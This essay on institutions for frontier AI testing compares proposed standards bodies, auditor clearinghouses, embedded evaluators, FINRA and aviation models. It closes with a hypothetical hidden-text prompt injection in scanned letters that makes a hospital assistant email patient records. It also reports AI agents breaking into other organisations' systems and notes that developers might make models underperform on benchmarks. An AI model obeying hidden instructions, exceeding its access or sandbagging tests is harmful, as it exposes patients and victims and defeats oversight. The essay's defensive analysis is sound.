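*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, proposes a US standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. A model would count as "frontier" if it reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body could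 also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Thirty days is longer than the two or three days that Irregular's customers usually allow. It would be enough for automated hacking tests but not for a study like the biology trial with novices, which took eight weeks of laboratory sessions. The body would need to start such studies during training or rely on studies of earlier models. Defining "frontier" by test scores also gives a developer that wants to avoid review a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. Hassabis expects the label to carry prestige, which may be enough incentive for a company trying to attract customers but not for one trying to hide something.

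Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The effort then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration for a draft executive order, while 李 emphasises public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. SAFA is roughly Hassabis's proposal without the federal supervisor.

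A clearinghouse would address the narrower problem of developers choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that accredits auditing firms and assigns them to audits. Industry would pay fees into a common scheme, so auditors would no longer have to please a particular client to get more work. This is probably the best answer so far to the conflict of interest in paid testing. But the fees are opt-in, so the developers that most need an audit could stay out unless a law like the Illinois one requires them to hire an auditor. The clearinghouse is a September 2026 proposal, and Congress would have to create it.

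Embedded evaluators are further along, at least as a promise. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic publicly committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman publicly promised the same for OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would be able to see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and publish their findings with limited restrictions. However, METR's agreement with Anthropic lasts only eight weeks. In November, Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps, and thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier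 Essay* that Amodei presents them as a minimum.

Permanent access would have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, because the evaluators could have searched OpenAI's records themselves. But people who work in an office for years make friends there and start to see problems as their colleagues do. Financial auditors face the same risk, and rotating them every few years is a common remedy.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the only one of the five with official deadlines. On 3 December, officials met six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should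 have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee will aim to have met to review compliance. The accord is voluntary and lets each company pick its own auditor, a practice the clearinghouse is meant to end.

| Function | SAFA | Hassabis's body | Clearinghouse | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Planned | Yes, based on benchmarks | For auditors | No | No |
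| Test standards | Planned | Yes | For auditors | No | Minimum standards for internal controls |
| Secure access | Support for outside testers | Up to 30 days before release | Through assigned auditors | Yes, and permanent | Through a hired auditor |
| Incident reporting | Planned | Only repair of serious flaws | Not a main aim | Evaluators can investigate and publish | Not among the December milestones |
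| Accreditation | Planned | Not set out | Yes | No | No |
| Independent funding | Not settled | Mostly from industry | Industry fees through a neutral body | Not settled | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Professional training | No | No | Indirectly, by supporting new firms | No | No |
| Peer-reviewed venues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Settling disputes | Not set out | Not set out | Only the choice of auditor | No | No |

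The bottom three rows are the emptiest, perhaps because these functions do little to calm a worried public this year. Thomas's own design for a FINRA-style body fills two of them. Companies would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. The licence would belong to the officer, so one who refused to sign could take the licence to another employer. A developer that contested a finding would first negotiate a remedy. It could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

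### International and scholarly bodies

The network of government institutes, founded in November 2024, comes closest to a shared measurement programme. Its members run joint tests, which show them where their methods give different results. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The network has no power over companies. Each institute has whatever access its own government can negotiate, and a change of government can alter the institute's mission.

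Some governments want new domestic powers. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would work with its AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. This would keep technical expertise and enforcement in separate bodies. The government has not yet published a bill, a start date or a definition of the models covered.

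International agreements have gone less far. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral among them. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments.

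The Singapore exchanges coordinate researchers rather than governments. The first, in April 2025, brought together over 100 participants from 11 countries and led to the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus gives people in rival countries a common list of problems but no money, computing power or access to models, so a problem can stay on the list for years without anyone working on it.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) includes both of the divided communities, AI safety and AI ethics, in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and another a year later. An association like this can bring together people who rarely write papers with each other, and it could set a code of conduct or run courses. But it can't force developers to do anything, and being a member doesn't prove that someone is skilled.

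Researchers have specialised conferences, such as AIES on ethics and society, which began in 2018, and SaTML on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which began in 2023, but most of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at much larger general conferences. Another place to publish interpretability papers would therefore add little. A dedicated journal would be more useful for capability tests, most of which get no outside review. It could use registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before anyone knows the result, so that a developer would find it harder to leave out a test that went badly. Some reviewers would need to sign confidentiality agreements, and reviews would have to be fast, because after nine months nobody may be using the model any more.

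Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched a centre in October 2026 that plans to train auditors and regulators and to test AI systems with African languages and data. It may later offer certificates, but allAfrica reports that this depends on validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Validating the methods first is sensible because the centre would otherwise have to defend its certificates with methods it had not checked.

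### FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for US brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires brokers to join. FINRA can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry, and members can appeal to the SEC and the courts. According to Thomas, its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

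One of FINRA's achievements is to have set a minimum standard of competence by having brokers across the country take the same examinations. Customers can also look up a broker's disciplinary record in a free public database. But FINRA has also failed badly. In 2009, a committee of its own board found that examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud of roughly $7 billion, despite warnings from several people. Common rules and compulsory membership do not help much if examiners fail to follow up a warning, as OpenAI's staff also found in June 2026.

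FINRA differs from an AI body in several ways. It has over 3,000 member firms, so losing one firm's fees barely affects its budget. An AI body with five equal members would lose a fifth of its budget if one left. Thomas would reduce this dependence by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to users. He would also require anyone with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations to join, and let the government supervisor, not the members, change that threshold.

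The rules for brokers also rest on decades of experience with a fairly stable set of offences. An examiner who finds that a broker traded without a client's permission knows that the broker broke a rule, but one who finds that a model cheated in 2% of its tests would first have to decide whether the tests were realistic and whether 2% is too much.

Most importantly, SAFA as planned would have no supervisor in the SEC's role. Thomas wants the supervisor to be able to demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's answer is inadequate. Otherwise, members would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He suggests building the supervisor out of CAISI. OpenAI had also proposed a stronger CAISI in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Strengthening CAISI would take money,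 since industry insiders doubt that it has enough expertise and funding to examine the most complex models, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

### Aviation accident investigation

In the US, Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. This independence matters because the regulator approved the aircraft, and its mistakes may have contributed to the crash. The Board can demand evidence, and it lets the manufacturer and the airline help establish the facts but not write the conclusions. It cannot fine anyone or ground a plane, but it publishes recommendations that the regulator has to answer.

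Investigators try to prevent the next accident and do not assign legal blame. US law bars people from using the Board's final reports in lawsuits for damages. Since 1976, a separate NASA system has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, removed the names and looked for patterns. The aviation regulator pays for the system but does not run it, and normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

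US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Better engines, instruments and training account for much of this, so we can't say how much accident investigations contributed. They clearly led to some specific fixes, though not always quickly. After fuel vapour exploded in a Boeing 747 in 1996 and killed 230 people, investigators called for changes to fuel tanks, but the regulator didn't require them until 2008.

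AI incidents are harder to investigate than plane crashes. People notice a crash, whereas Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Airliners must carry recorders that survive a crash, but AI developers largely decide for themselves which records to keep, and METR had to ask OpenAI for records. A crash investigation often takes a year or more, which is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for 25 years but too slow for a model that its developer replaces after six months. An AI investigator would have to issue early warnings and accept that some will be wrong.

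Still, aviation seems the better guide to incidents, and FINRA to everyday rules and licences. Aviation also gives a reason not to put every function in one organisation. If a model passed SAFA's tests and then attacked somebody, a different organisation should investigate why.

Australia may adopt part of this approach. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, a review recommended that the government explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of the new regulator does not mention limits on how officials may use what companies report. This could matter a lot, because a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will ask its lawyers before it tells anyone.

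### Objections and replies

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris call, so his objection is to who writes the rules. Expensive tests can burden smaller competitors. Abdu and Jacobs argue in a Yale law journal that companies describe their own benchmarks in the language of standards, which gives corporate expertise an authority it may not deserve.

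Thomas replies that good design can limit capture. In his plan, independent members would hold a majority on the board, all member companies would elect the industry's representatives, and the supervisor would decide who has to join. The companies would also watch each other, since each gains when a rival has to meet a costly rule. But a new independent member would need the support of most of the industry's representatives, who could reject anyone they expect to be strict. The supervisor is not a complete safeguard either, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. SAFA could adopt an independent majority without waiting for a law, and whether it does will be a good early test of its intentions.

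A common body might also fix its standards too early. A test suite written for chatbots would have been little use for finding agents that break out of a test. Hassabis would keep the tests voluntary until they prove effective and update them perhaps every quarter, retiring those that have become too easy. But if the tests change often, nobody can tell whether a better score means a safer model or an easier test. Exam boards solve this by repeating some secret questions from one year to the next, and AI testers could do the same. They could also standardise what developers must report before setting standards for model performance.

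Unity may also displace rival approaches. Suppose two groups test for deception with different methods, each of which misses 30% of deceptive models. If the misses are independent, the two groups together miss only 9%. If a standards body picks one method and the other group adopts it, they miss 30%. The risk is greatest with a single authority, because developers will mainly pay for the test they have to pass. Shared definitions do nearly the opposite, since they let people with rival methods compare results. An authority could protect some variety by accepting several methods and funding people who try to show that its official tests are wrong.

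Secrecy limits cooperation even among people who want it. A shared database of weaknesses would be very useful to attackers, and companies don't want rivals to see how they train their models. Some tests of cyber and biological dangers require security clearances, which foreign nationals generally can't get, so Thomas concludes that foreign firms could not be full members. Competition law is another obstacle, and Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions so that companies can cooperate on safety.

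Computer security has a partial solution, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies first and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works when a company can repair the flaw in time, but less well for weaknesses in models, since retraining may not remove them and nobody can recall published weights.

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta thinks each developer should take responsibility for its own products. Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. An advantage of this position is that a company can't excuse a disaster by pointing out that its model passed the official test. The position is also consistent with Meta's signing of the accord, which so far asks each company to improve its own controls.

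But a developer has good reason to protect its own customers and much less reason to protect strangers. The organisations that AI agents attacked in 2026 had not agreed to take part in any test. Lawsuits can make a company pay afterwards, but only if the victims can show whose agent was responsible and the company can afford to cover the damage. A company acting alone also can't know that a rival has just found the same flaw, or that both rely on the same faulty contractor. These problems are a stronger argument for shared warnings and incident reports, which leave Meta free to decide how to build its products, than for one body that approves every release.

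### One weakness, from discovery to certificate

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads referral letters and emails replies. An accredited body has certified that instructions hidden in letters succeed against one version of it in less than 1% of attempts. A doctoral student then discovers that pale grey text in the margin of a scanned letter can make the assistant send a patient's record to a stranger. It works in 30 of her 200 attempts, or 15%.

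She reports this to a common incident desk, using a standard form to record the model version, her level of access, every attempt she made and how she judged success. The desk sends the report to an accredited laboratory with secure access to the same version. Two days later the laboratory has confirmed the problem, succeeding in 26 of 200 attempts with its own letters. Today the student would probably write to the developer, and the hospital might hear about the problem months later at a conference, if at all.

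On the third day, the desk confidentially warns four other developers, because attacks often carry over between models. Two of them find that this one works on theirs. Each developer has to report whether the attack works and what it has done about it, but nothing about its training. The desk also tells the certifier, which suspends the part of the certificate that covers sending email. The hospital switches that function off and keeps using the assistant to summarise letters, which staff check before they reply.

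The detection team builds a filter for text in the margins within a week. It blocks the student's letters but also many harmless ones with stamps or handwritten notes, so the trainers retrain the model as well. The laboratory gives them some of the successful letters and keeps the rest for retesting. The analysts also revise their threat model, which had assumed that an attacker would need access to the hospital's computers, when anyone who can post a letter can try.

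The developer objects to the laboratory's retest because the testers know the exact wording of the assistant's instructions, which an outsider would not. A panel with members from neither side rules that a former employee could know it, so the testers keep their access. They write 600 new letters, varied enough to count as roughly independent trials, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the failure rate for letters of this kind is probably below 0.5%, which is under the certificate's limit.

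In the seventh week, the certifier withdraws the old certificate and issues one for the repaired version. The new certificate adds text in page margins to the list of attacks tested, and it expires if the developer changes the software that reads scanned pages. The standards body adds the laboratory's letters to its secret tests, and the student publishes her method after 90 days. The hospital turns email back on, but now has a member of staff approve any message that contains a patient's record.
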